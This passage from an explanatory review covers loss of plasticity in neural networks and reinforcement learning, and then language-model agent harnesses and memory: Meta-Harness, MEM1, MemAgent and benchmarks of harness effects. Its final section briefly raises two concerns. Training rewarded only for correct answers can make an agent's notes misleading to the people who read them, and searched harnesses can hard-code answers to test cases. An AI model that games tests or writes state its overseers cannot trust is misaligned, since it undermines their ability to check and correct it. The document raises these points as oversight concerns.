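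A unit with an output of 0.5 and outgoing weights of 0.2 and −0.4 has a score of $0.5 \times (0.2 + 0.4) = 0.3$. A unit with an output of 2 and outgoing weights of 0.01 and 0.02 scores 0.06, so the algorithm replaces it first, although it is four times as active. A new unit has outgoing weights of zero and therefore a score of zero, so it needs protection from replacement until it matures. In the 100-class experiment, the last layer had 512 units and the replacement fraction was 0.00001 per update, so the algorithm replaced about one unit in that layer every 200 updates.

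This removed the loss of plasticity in both image experiments. On the 5,000th pair of ImageNet classes, the network reached its best accuracy after 10 passes through the images, while a new network needed about 125, so the trained network was also benefiting from earlier tasks. The ant kept most or all of its ability to adapt, though the researchers added a small penalty on large weights because the method was otherwise very sensitive to its settings.

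Like simpler forms of generate and test, the algorithm can discard a feature that an earlier task needs. Its score also doesn't suit every network. Tanh units have outputs between −1 and 1, and one stuck near 0.99 has a large $|h|$ but can hardly change. For robots that learn from each observation as it arrives, *An Analysis of Streaming Deep Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Continual Learning* (2026) replaces $|h|$ with $1 - h^2$, which is about 0.02 for the stuck unit and 0.75 for a unit with an output of 0.5.

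Dohare and colleagues argue that lasting plasticity needs a random component in addition to gradient descent, but their results don't fully support this. On the ImageNet pairs, a simple penalty on large weights, which adds no randomness, also kept performance improving for at least 5,000 tasks.

### Resets, regularisation, normalisation and activation functions

The most drastic remedy is to reset the whole network and retrain it on stored experience. This suits SAC, but PPO stores so little experience that it would have to start over. ReDo resets only inactive units. In a preliminary test on the ant task, PPO with ReDo and a weight penalty did much better than standard PPO but worse than PPO with the penalty alone.

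That penalty, L2 regularisation, adds $\lambda \sum w^2$ to the loss and so keeps weights small. On the ant, it prevented the decline only when it was strong enough to stop the agent from finding the best ways of walking. Combined with continual backpropagation, a penalty ten times weaker was enough. Shrink and Perturb shrinks all weights slightly and adds a little random noise. *Directions of Curvature as an Explanation for Loss of Plasticity* (2023) describes another variant, which pulls weights towards their starting values $w_0$ instead of towards zero:

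$$\lambda \sum (w - w_0)^2$$

The evidence on normalisation conflicts. Dohare and colleagues found that it helped at first on the scrambled digits but later made the decline worse. Lyle and colleagues found that layer normalisation, which rescales a layer's inputs to mean 0 and variance 1, worked very well with L2 regularisation. With both, three types of network tended to improve over 20 tasks. One possible reason for the difference is that Dohare's version relied on running averages, which become out of date when the task changes, while layer normalisation uses only the current example. Dohare's test was also longer, at 800 tasks. In reinforcement learning, Lyle and colleagues got modest improvements from layer normalisation across 57 Atari games, but L2 regularisation interfered with learning.

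One recommended remedy for drifting targets is to turn each one into probabilities over a fixed grid. With grid points at 0, 10 and 20, a target of 13 becomes 70% on 10 and 30% on 20. The network can then represent a large value without producing a large output.

Changing the activation function can keep units alive. Leaky ReLU lets a small signal through when the input is negative, so a unit can't die completely. But if all its inputs fall on one side of zero, the unit just multiplies them by a constant, and the network loses some of its ability to represent complicated patterns. Lyle and colleagues call these "zombie units". Nakatsuka and Kubo designed a function, kunekune, whose curved part widens as the unit's inputs spread out. On random labels, it kept accuracy at 96% to 99%, while a network with a standard smooth function, ELU, fell to chance. It also removed the loss of learning ability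 on the ImageNet pairs, and 70% to 80% of that loss on the scrambled digits.

### Does gradual change avoid the problem?

Many of these tests change the task abruptly, a common criticism of such benchmarks. Liu and Mou (2026), in *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?*, tested whether the suddenness itself does the damage. They inserted intermediate tasks between the old task and the new one, in ways that depended on what had changed:

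- If the labels changed, they blended them. Suppose a picture's label has to change from class 3 to class 7 out of ten. A quarter of the way through, the target is 55% on class 3 and 5% on each other class. Halfway through, it is 10% on every class, and then the share of class 7 rises.
- If the pixels moved, they averaged the old and new images.
- For other changes, they mixed examples from the two tasks and gradually increased the share from the new one.

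A network that learned random labels for handwritten digits fell from 100% accuracy to guessing within 50 tasks when the tasks changed suddenly. When each change was spread over 50 small steps, accuracy stayed almost perfect, and two steps gave a result in between. A small language model that had to learn a series of ciphers showed the same pattern.

Liu and Mou explain this by treating the loss as a landscape with basins. Training brings the weights to the bottom of one basin. If the task changes a little, the basin moves a little, so the weights are still inside it and training can move them to its new lowest point. After a sudden change, the weights may be outside the basin and get stuck at a point with higher loss.

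Their proof describes a small change in the loss as $g(\theta) = f(W\theta)$, where $f$ is the old loss, $g$ is the new one and $W$ is close to 1, or to the identity matrix if there are many weights. Suppose the old loss is lowest at $\theta = 10$, in a basin that runs from 9 to 11. With $W = 1.02$, the lowest point moves to about 9.8 and the basin to between about 8.8 and 10.8, so the old weight of 10 is still inside. With $W = 2$, the basin runs from 4.5 to 5.5, far from the old weight.

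The proof generously assumes that each new task only stretches the loss landscape in this way. Stretching never changes the depth of the basins, so the basin the network already occupies is guaranteed to contain a solution to the new task as good as the last one. A real new task may have its best solution somewhere else. Liu and Mou also suggest their method for sudden changes. An agent would then have to store old data and keep training on outdated examples for a while, which could be harmful if, for example, the floor had already become slippery.

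Lyle and colleagues found a similar effect. They changed the same total number of random labels in each run but varied how many changed at once. Changing 1% at a time hardly affected learning, while changing 10% at a time harmed it much more.

Gradual change does not always prevent the loss. Dohare and colleagues tested a small regression problem in which a single input bit flipped every so often. Over 3 million examples, the error eventually rose with all six activation functions they tried, and with ReLU and tanh it reached that of a linear model. The learner had five hidden units, while the network that produced the correct answers had 100, so it was too small to represent its world, as in the Big World Hypothesis.

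Language models can lose plasticity without any change in the data. Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, trained models with 5 million to 314 million weights on eight languages in turn, and regularly tested how quickly a copy of each model could learn Vietnamese. All of them eventually got slower at it. So did three smaller models that trained on a constant mixture of the eight languages. The effects were fairly small, and larger models held out longer:

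$$T = 1.3 \times 10^{-5}\, P^{0.83}$$

Here $P$ is the number of weights and $T$ the number of 5-billion-token tasks before the decline starts. Doubling a model's size delays the decline by a factor of about 1.8. None of the usual warning signs tracked the decline in every model. Of the three models examined most closely, the 12-million-weight model lost the most plasticity, but its share of inactive units didn't rise after the fifth cycle of languages.

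### Noise and unstable values

Real sensors and motors are noisy, and noise can interact with loss of plasticity in either direction. Bordne and Biedenkapp (2026), in *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning*, trained SAC on three simulated walking and running tasks, adding random noise to the observations or actions. To measure plasticity, they trained the agent's value network to shift each of its outputs by a random amount, and measured the fraction of the error it removed in a fixed number of updates. If the error falls from 0.5 to 0.1, the plasticity is 0.8.

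On the harder task of making a four-legged robot run, more observation noise made more agents lose their plasticity, and those that lost it mostly failed to learn. On the easiest task, a two-legged runner, agents kept more plasticity with noise. Bordne and Biedenkapp suggest that the noise may have stopped them from settling too early on simple behaviour.

Resetting all the networks every 200,000 steps helped on the two harder tasks, and across the three tasks its advantage grew with observation noise. Adding layer normalisation to the resets made the results worse at every noise level. Two remedies that work separately may therefore interfere with each other, although the study covered only three tasks and five runs per setting.

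In the hardest setting, the running robot with the most observation noise, the main problem was that the agent's value estimates grew out of control, rather than gradual loss of plasticity. Each estimate is the training target for another, so overestimates can compound, and the resulting huge targets also damage plasticity. Bordne and Biedenkapp conclude that in noisy environments, keeping SAC's value learning stable matters more than preventing overfitting to early experience.

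PPO usually explores by drawing each action from a bell curve around its preferred action. Grieco, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) found in *Bridging Exploration and Loss of Plasticity in On-Policy Reinforcement Learning* that the width of this curve also significantly affects how much plasticity the agent loses.

### Forager: a small view of a changing world

In most of these experiments, the network's input at each moment contains all the information it needs. *Forager* (Tang, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) instead introduces a test in which an agent sees only the squares around it as it moves through a grid that wraps at the edges, collecting good mushrooms and avoiding bad ones.

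In one version, mushrooms worth 30 points grow back slowly on one side of the map, and mushrooms worth 1 point grow back quickly on the other. With a wide view, DQN did about as well as a search program that knew the whole map. With a view of 7 by 7 squares, it collected almost only the 1-point mushrooms and never learned to go and check whether the 30-point ones had grown back.

A harder version adds a change that the agent can't see. Purple and orange mushrooms grow in two areas, and their values switch every 250,000 steps:

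| | Purple, top area | Orange, top area | Purple, bottom area | Orange, bottom area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the switch | +4 | −2 | −8 | −14 |
| After the switch | −14 | −8 | −2 | +4 |

Averaged over the four cases, each colour is worth −5. An agent that never learned where it was or which values applied would therefore do best to eat nothing, which is another example of the ceiling argument. DQN and PPO relearned after every switch. PPO got much worse over time and DQN slightly worse, and both performed well below the search program. When the researchers turned off learning halfway through the 10 million steps, both agents did worse still, which shows that they had been adapting.

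All the agents already used layer normalisation. The researchers then added other remedies and, separately, two forms of memory:

| Addition | DQN | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| L2 regularisation | no significant gain | removed most of the loss |
| Pull towards the starting weights | better | removed the loss |
| Shrink and Perturb | no significant gain | removed most of the loss |
| CReLU, which keeps both the positive and the negative part of each unit's input | better | not tested |
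| ReDo | better | not tested |
| Running average of recent rewards | much better, equal to ReDo | much better, but still a slow decline |
| Recurrent network | better, but behind the running average | no loss, best of all learning agents |

None of the plasticity remedies brought an agent close to the search program's performance. The recurrent version of PPO came very close, and even the running average of rewards helped a great deal. Suppose the average keeps 90% of its old value at each step. A mushroom worth −8 lowers it by 0.8, and ten steps later it is still about 0.28 lower, so for a while the agent can tell that it is in the wrong place or that the values have switched.

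These agents benefit from state construction, which means using past observations, as the windy catching game also required. To an agent without memory, every switch looks like a new task that it has to relearn. An agent with memory can treat the switch as a hidden fact about its situation, like the wind. Recurrent PPO still did worse when its learning stopped halfway, so it hadn't learned the whole pattern. But this frozen version, like the frozen agents with a running average, did better than the frozen agents without memory. The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, because the recurrent layer also had twice as many outputs as the layer it replaced.

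In the last version, the tasks never end. There are four areas, each with its own kind of mushroom, whose value rises and falls over time. Every 100 steps, a signal shows for 10 steps which area is currently best, and the agent has to remember it. Once the agent has eaten 10,000 mushrooms of one kind, a new kind with a different colour and pattern of values replaces it. All the PPO agents stopped improving early in the 10 million steps. Recurrent PPO with a running average of rewards did slightly better than the others but far worse than a search program with the same small view, although that program was also told the mushrooms' current values.

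## Do language-model agents learn their own state?

The recurrent agent in Forager carried a summary of its past from one step to the next. A language model, a neural network that continues text, normally carries nothing over between calls. An agent built on one gets all its information about the current task from its context window, the text the model receives before it writes its next action. That text can include instructions, earlier messages, summaries, notes, and the results of tools such as a search engine.

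The software around the model, called the harness, assembles this text. *MedicalHarness* (2026) defines a harness as three procedures. One selects what the model sees, one carries out the model's actions and updates what is stored, and one ends the run. In simplified form, each step is

$$c_t = C(s_t) \qquad a_t \sim \pi(\cdot \mid c_t) \qquad s_{t+1} = U(s_t, a_t).$$

Here $s_t$ is everything the harness has stored, $c_t$ is the context, $\pi$ is the model, and $C$ and $U$ are the first two procedures. This is state construction, and the ceiling argument applies to it. In the windy catching game, a harness could supply the missing information with one line of text, "the ball moved left last time".

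The model also represents the text internally. Each layer turns it into long lists of numbers, which are learned features like those of an encoder. Developers usually keep the weights fixed while the agent is in use, so it resembles an agent with a frozen pre-trained encoder. But someone or something has to choose the input text. Engineers can write rules for choosing it, the model can edit its own notes, a program can search for a better harness, or reinforcement learning can train the model to write a useful memory.

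### Rules, notes and search on one test

Lee, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *Meta-Harness*, compared three of these arrangements on the same task with the same frozen model. The model received labelled examples and then had to classify new cases, for instance by predicting criminal charges from a description of the facts. Only the text that the harness kept from the examples could improve its answers. These are the average accuracies on three datasets, with the amount of text added to the context (a token is a word or part of a word):

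| What the harness puts in the context | Accuracy | Added tokens |
|---|---|---|
| No examples | 27.4% | 0 |
| Written rule: 8 examples | 34.3% | 2,000 |
| Written rule: 32 examples | 35.4% | 7,900 |
| Written rule: all examples | 40.8% | 12,300 |
| Notes that the model edits (ACE) | 40.9% | 50,800 |
| Whatever the searched program selects | 48.6% | 11,400 |

In ACE (Agentic Context Engineering), the model reflects on its experience and accumulates notes. The notes did no better than copying out every example, and they took four times as much text. On nine other datasets, the notes did slightly better, scoring 70.2% against 68.2% for keeping every example. Keeping every example can also reduce accuracy, as going beyond 32 examples did on seven of those nine datasets.

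The last row comes from an automatic search over harness code:

1. A folder holds the code, scores and full logs of every harness tried so far.
2. A coding agent, which is a language model that can read files and write programs, looks through the folder and writes new harnesses.
3. The system tests them on a set of practice cases and adds the results to the folder.

In this test the search ran for 20 rounds and produced 40 harnesses. It resembles generate and test, except that the coding agent can read why earlier candidates failed. When the coding agent saw only code and scores, its median harness scored 34.6% on the practice cases. Adding written summaries of the logs gave 34.9%, while the raw logs gave 50.0%. The coding agent has its own state, and the summaries left out information it needed.

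The best harness also scored 73.1% on the nine other datasets, ahead of ACE. The Bitter Lesson predicts this kind of result, though the search started from hand-designed harnesses, including ACE. The evidence from TerminalBench-2, a set of 89 command-line tasks, is weaker. The search improved on the better of its two starting harnesses only slightly, from 74.7% to 76.4%, and the researchers searched and tested on the same tasks.

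Notes also go out of date when an agent works for a long time, because the facts behind them change. In *Agents in the Large*, Dou, Jia and colleagues (2026) point out that repeated failures after an interface has changed show that a stored procedure is obsolete, but a single failure doesn't. An agent that looks only at its current task can't tell these cases apart. They propose that agents also run maintenance tasks, which check and correct what later tasks will rely on.

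### Training the memory with the task

Unlike ACE, *MEM1* (Zhou, Qu and colleagues, 2025) trains the model to write better notes, using reinforcement learning. Its 7-billion-parameter model answers questions with the help of a search tool. At each turn, the model writes a short internal state that combines its earlier notes with the latest search results. The harness then deletes the earlier turns, so the model loses anything it left out of that state. The reward depends only on correct answers.

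Each training task combined two questions. The researchers then tested the model on tasks with up to 16:

| Agent | Correct, out of 2 | Correct, out of 16 | Longest context on 16 questions (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14-billion-weight model, full history | 0.73 | 0.57 | 3,840 |
| 7-billion-weight model, full history | 0.27 | 0.17 | 4,330 |
| The same with MEM1's deletion rule, untrained | 0.26 | 0.40 | 1,330 |
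| The same with the rule and a separate memory store | 0.29 | 0.73 | 1,880 |
| DeepResearcher, trained to search, full history | 0.54 | 0.07 | 4,890 |
| MEM1 | 0.71 | 1.97 | 1,040 |

With the same deletion rule, training raised the score on 16 questions about fivefold. Some of that gain must come from better searching, because training improved the agent's whole behaviour, not just its notes. DeepResearcher, which had also learned to search but kept its full history, failed almost completely on the long tasks. MEM1's relative advantage is large, but it still answered only one question in eight.

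MEM1's deletion rule can lower the performance of a model that hasn't been trained to use it. On a simulated shopping site, OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 25.5 with its full history and 13.8 under the rule.

Yu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *MemAgent*, applied a similar idea to long documents. The model reads 5,000 tokens at a time, together with a memory of 1,024 tokens, and then overwrites the memory. At the end, it answers a question from the memory alone. Training has to give credit to notes written long before the answer, so every step of an attempt receives the same credit:

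$$A_i = R_i - \bar{R}$$

$R_i$ is 1 if attempt $i$ ends in the right answer and 0 if not, and $\bar{R}$ is the average over several attempts at the same question. If one attempt in four succeeds, every note in that attempt gets a credit of 0.75 and every note in the others gets −0.25. A useful note in a failed attempt therefore gets negative credit, and this error can average out only over many attempts.

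The trained model with 7 billion weights answered 81% of questions correctly on documents of 7,000 tokens and 72% on documents of 3.5 million tokens, for which it rewrites its memory about 700 times. A model of the same size, built to read up to a million tokens at once, fell from 62% to zero at 896,000 tokens. The two models differ in both reading method and training, so MEM1's comparison is a cleaner test of what training adds.

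In both systems, the model learned what to write, but people decided that there would be a single memory, how long it could be and when the harness would delete the rest. Both also need tasks whose answers a program can check.

### Stored state, changed weights, or both?

An agent can improve from experience by changing its stored text, its weights, or both. *Continual Learning Exam* (Zhao, Tu and colleagues, 2026) treats all three cases as one kind of update, in which experience $e$ turns an old pair into a new one:

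$$(\theta, s) \;\xrightarrow{\;e\;}\; (\theta', s')$$

$\theta$ stands for the weights and $s$ for what the harness stores between tasks. An agent that only edits its notes changes $s$. Training changed MEM1's $\theta$, but when in use, MEM1 changes only its text.

The exam consists of 120 professional tasks, such as maintaining the design of a computer chip. Each task has five linked assignments, and the agent has to pass one to see the next. The researchers tested 17 combinations of harness and model. The models' weights stayed fixed, but each agent could carry notes and skills from task to task. The best combination, Claude Opus 5 in Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, passed 42.2% of the assignments with one submission each. It passed 47.7% when it got feedback after a failure and one chance to revise. The median gain from feedback and revision across the 17 combinations was 5.3 points.

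These gains don't show that the agents learned anything lasting, because a second attempt with feedback helps even an agent that forgets everything afterwards. Zhao and colleagues identify the missing control, which is to run the same agents again and wipe their stored knowledge before each task. The falling pass rates within tasks are equally weak evidence. The median combination passed the first assignment in 62.5% of tasks and all five in 8.3%, but even an agent with an independent 70% chance of passing each assignment would pass all five in $0.7^5$, or 17%, of tasks.

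The harness clearly affected the results. On six shared models with two submissions, Hermes-Agent passed an average of 28.2% of assignments and OpenClaw 16.8%. The harnesses also differ in ways other than memory, so the gap can't be attributed to stored experience alone.

*WHALE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) offers better evidence on changing both the weights and the harness, though its agents practised one kind of task at a time. The method briefly trains the weights on the model's own successful attempts, runs the Meta-Harness search for the updated model, and repeats. On mathematics, chess puzzles and questions that need a search tool, it scored between 7.7 and 24.4 points higher than changing only the weights or only the harness. The scores are each run's best result on the test questions, which inflates the scores of every method.

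On the search questions, harness search did more than training the weights to put the right information into the state, but training did more to help the model use it. Harness search alone raised the share of attempts that retrieved a document containing the answer from 27% to 61%, while training improved that share only modestly. Once such a document was in the context, the trained model found the answer up to 80% of the time, compared with 57% for the untrained model with a searched harness.

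In mathematics, the untrained model hit its length limit in 96% of responses, and harness search alone reached 0.4% accuracy. Training alone reached 15.4%, doing all the training before all the searching reached 15.6%, and alternating the two reached 24.8%. Kim and colleagues think that long training fits the model too closely to its first harness, so it works poorly with the next one. *Your Policy Is Secretly a Harness* (Mu, 2026) gives a theoretical reason for this. A trained model's preferences among actions reflect how strongly its harness favoured each one. In Mu's tests on simple web pages, some new harnesses allowed a higher maximum performance but did worse than the original with a fixed model. Each beat the original after the model had trained further with the new harness.

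### Do engineered harnesses become obsolete?

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, holds that harnesses contain assumptions about what a model can't do, and that these go out of date. In an example from Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to finish tasks too early as it approached its context limit, so engineers added a rule that cleared the context. Anthropic reports that the assumption behind this rule no longer held when it moved the harness to Claude Opus 4.5. Its *Agent Harness Design* (2026) accordingly treats removing parts of a harness as a normal stage of the work. A rule that only makes up for one model's weakness is useful for few runs, so by the break-even rule it has to take little effort to build.

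Osmani's *Agent Harness Engineering* takes the opposite view, that the difference between what models can do and what people see them do is "largely a harness gap". It recommends turning every agent mistake into a permanent rule.

Two studies from October 2026 seem to contradict each other. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, ran seven models in three harnesses on software repair tasks, and also repeated runs with nothing changed. On the 45 hardest tasks, swapping the harness changed the outcome of a median of 13% of tasks, the same as a rerun. Across four models and more than 400 tasks, Claude Code, which has many tools and automatically compresses a long history, differed by an average of only 0.2 points from mini-SWE-agent, which has one tool and no context management.

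Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Right Fit*, found much larger effects on 63 difficult command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench 4. This is the share of tasks that two strong models solved:

| Harness | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| OpenHands | 57.1% | 49.2% |
| openJiuwen | 41.3% | 54.0% |
| DeepSeek Harness | 34.9% | 52.4% |
| PI | 30.2% | 60.3% |
| The vendor's own (Claude Code or Codex) | 49.2% | 55.6% |

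Claude scored higher than GPT in OpenHands, but GPT scored 30 points higher than Claude in PI. Li and colleagues scored one run per task, and Liu and Han calculate that a test with 45 tasks detects a difference of a dozen points only about half the time. The eight-point difference between OpenHands and Claude Code could therefore be noise, but noise is a much less likely explanation for Claude's 27-point drop from OpenHands to PI.

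Other results from the second half of 2026 are mixed on how much the harness matters. *PolyWorkBench* (2026) reports a success rate of 0.923 for Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code and 0.698 in Codex, while GLM-5.1's rate varied by at most 0.009 across harnesses. In *Beyond Final Scores* (2026), which used long AI research tasks, the best of three runs changed by at most 0.035 for any model. *The Harness Is the Model* (2026) tested compliance with banking rules and found that the harness had a significant effect for two of four models. One of those two was right in 93.6% of cases when a reviewing step checked its work and in 82.1% when it could reach the bank's policy only by searching for it.

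If harnesses were becoming obsolete, stronger models should depend on them less. Liu and Han's results for Claude Opus 5.5 fit this, since it solved 36 to 38 of the 45 hardest tasks in every harness, but their results for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Opus 4.8 don't.

The causes of the large gaps are more informative than their size. Liu and Han link one model's eight- to nine-point deficit in the harness OpenCode to responses that hit the length limit, which OpenCode doesn't continue. Li and colleagues found that PI sets no time limit on commands, so 34 runs got stuck waiting for a command that never finished, and the model received no sign that anything was wrong. GPT did well in PI partly because it set its own time limits. A better model can learn to set time limits, or to finish its work without a reset, but it can't use an error message or a bank policy that never reaches its context. Rules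 that compensate for weak behaviour should therefore become unnecessary sooner than the parts of a harness that deliver information.

### State that people can read

The recurrent agent in Forager stores its past as a list of numbers that people can't interpret. MemAgent stores its past as ordinary text, so a person can find a wrong name in the memory and correct it before the agent continues. People can also read and correct a harness found by search. Lee, Nair and colleagues note that answers hard-coded for particular test cases are visible in a program, unlike overfitting in a network's weights.

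When the harness deletes the history, the model can learn about the earlier part of the run only from the stored text, which in this respect works like a concept bottleneck. If an earlier search result is no longer in that text, a reader can rule out that the agent acted on it after the deletion.

The text in an agent's context doesn't show how the model uses it. The model turns that text into an action through a long computation on lists of numbers, which also depends on what it learned in training. Suppose a shopping agent's notes record that the customer wants the cheapest kettle, and the agent buys a well-known brand that happens to be cheapest. The note may have decided the purchase, or training may have made the model likely to pick that brand anyway. One way to find out is to change the note to "the quietest kettle" and see whether the choice changes, much as researchers hid the opponent's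 paddle in Pong.

Training can also make a text state less readable. MEM1's reward counts correct answers, so a note that helps the model answer correctly gets the same reward whether it is clear or misleading to a person. Length also makes a text state hard to read in full. One version of MemAgent's memory takes a few minutes to read, but the longest documents produce about 700 versions.
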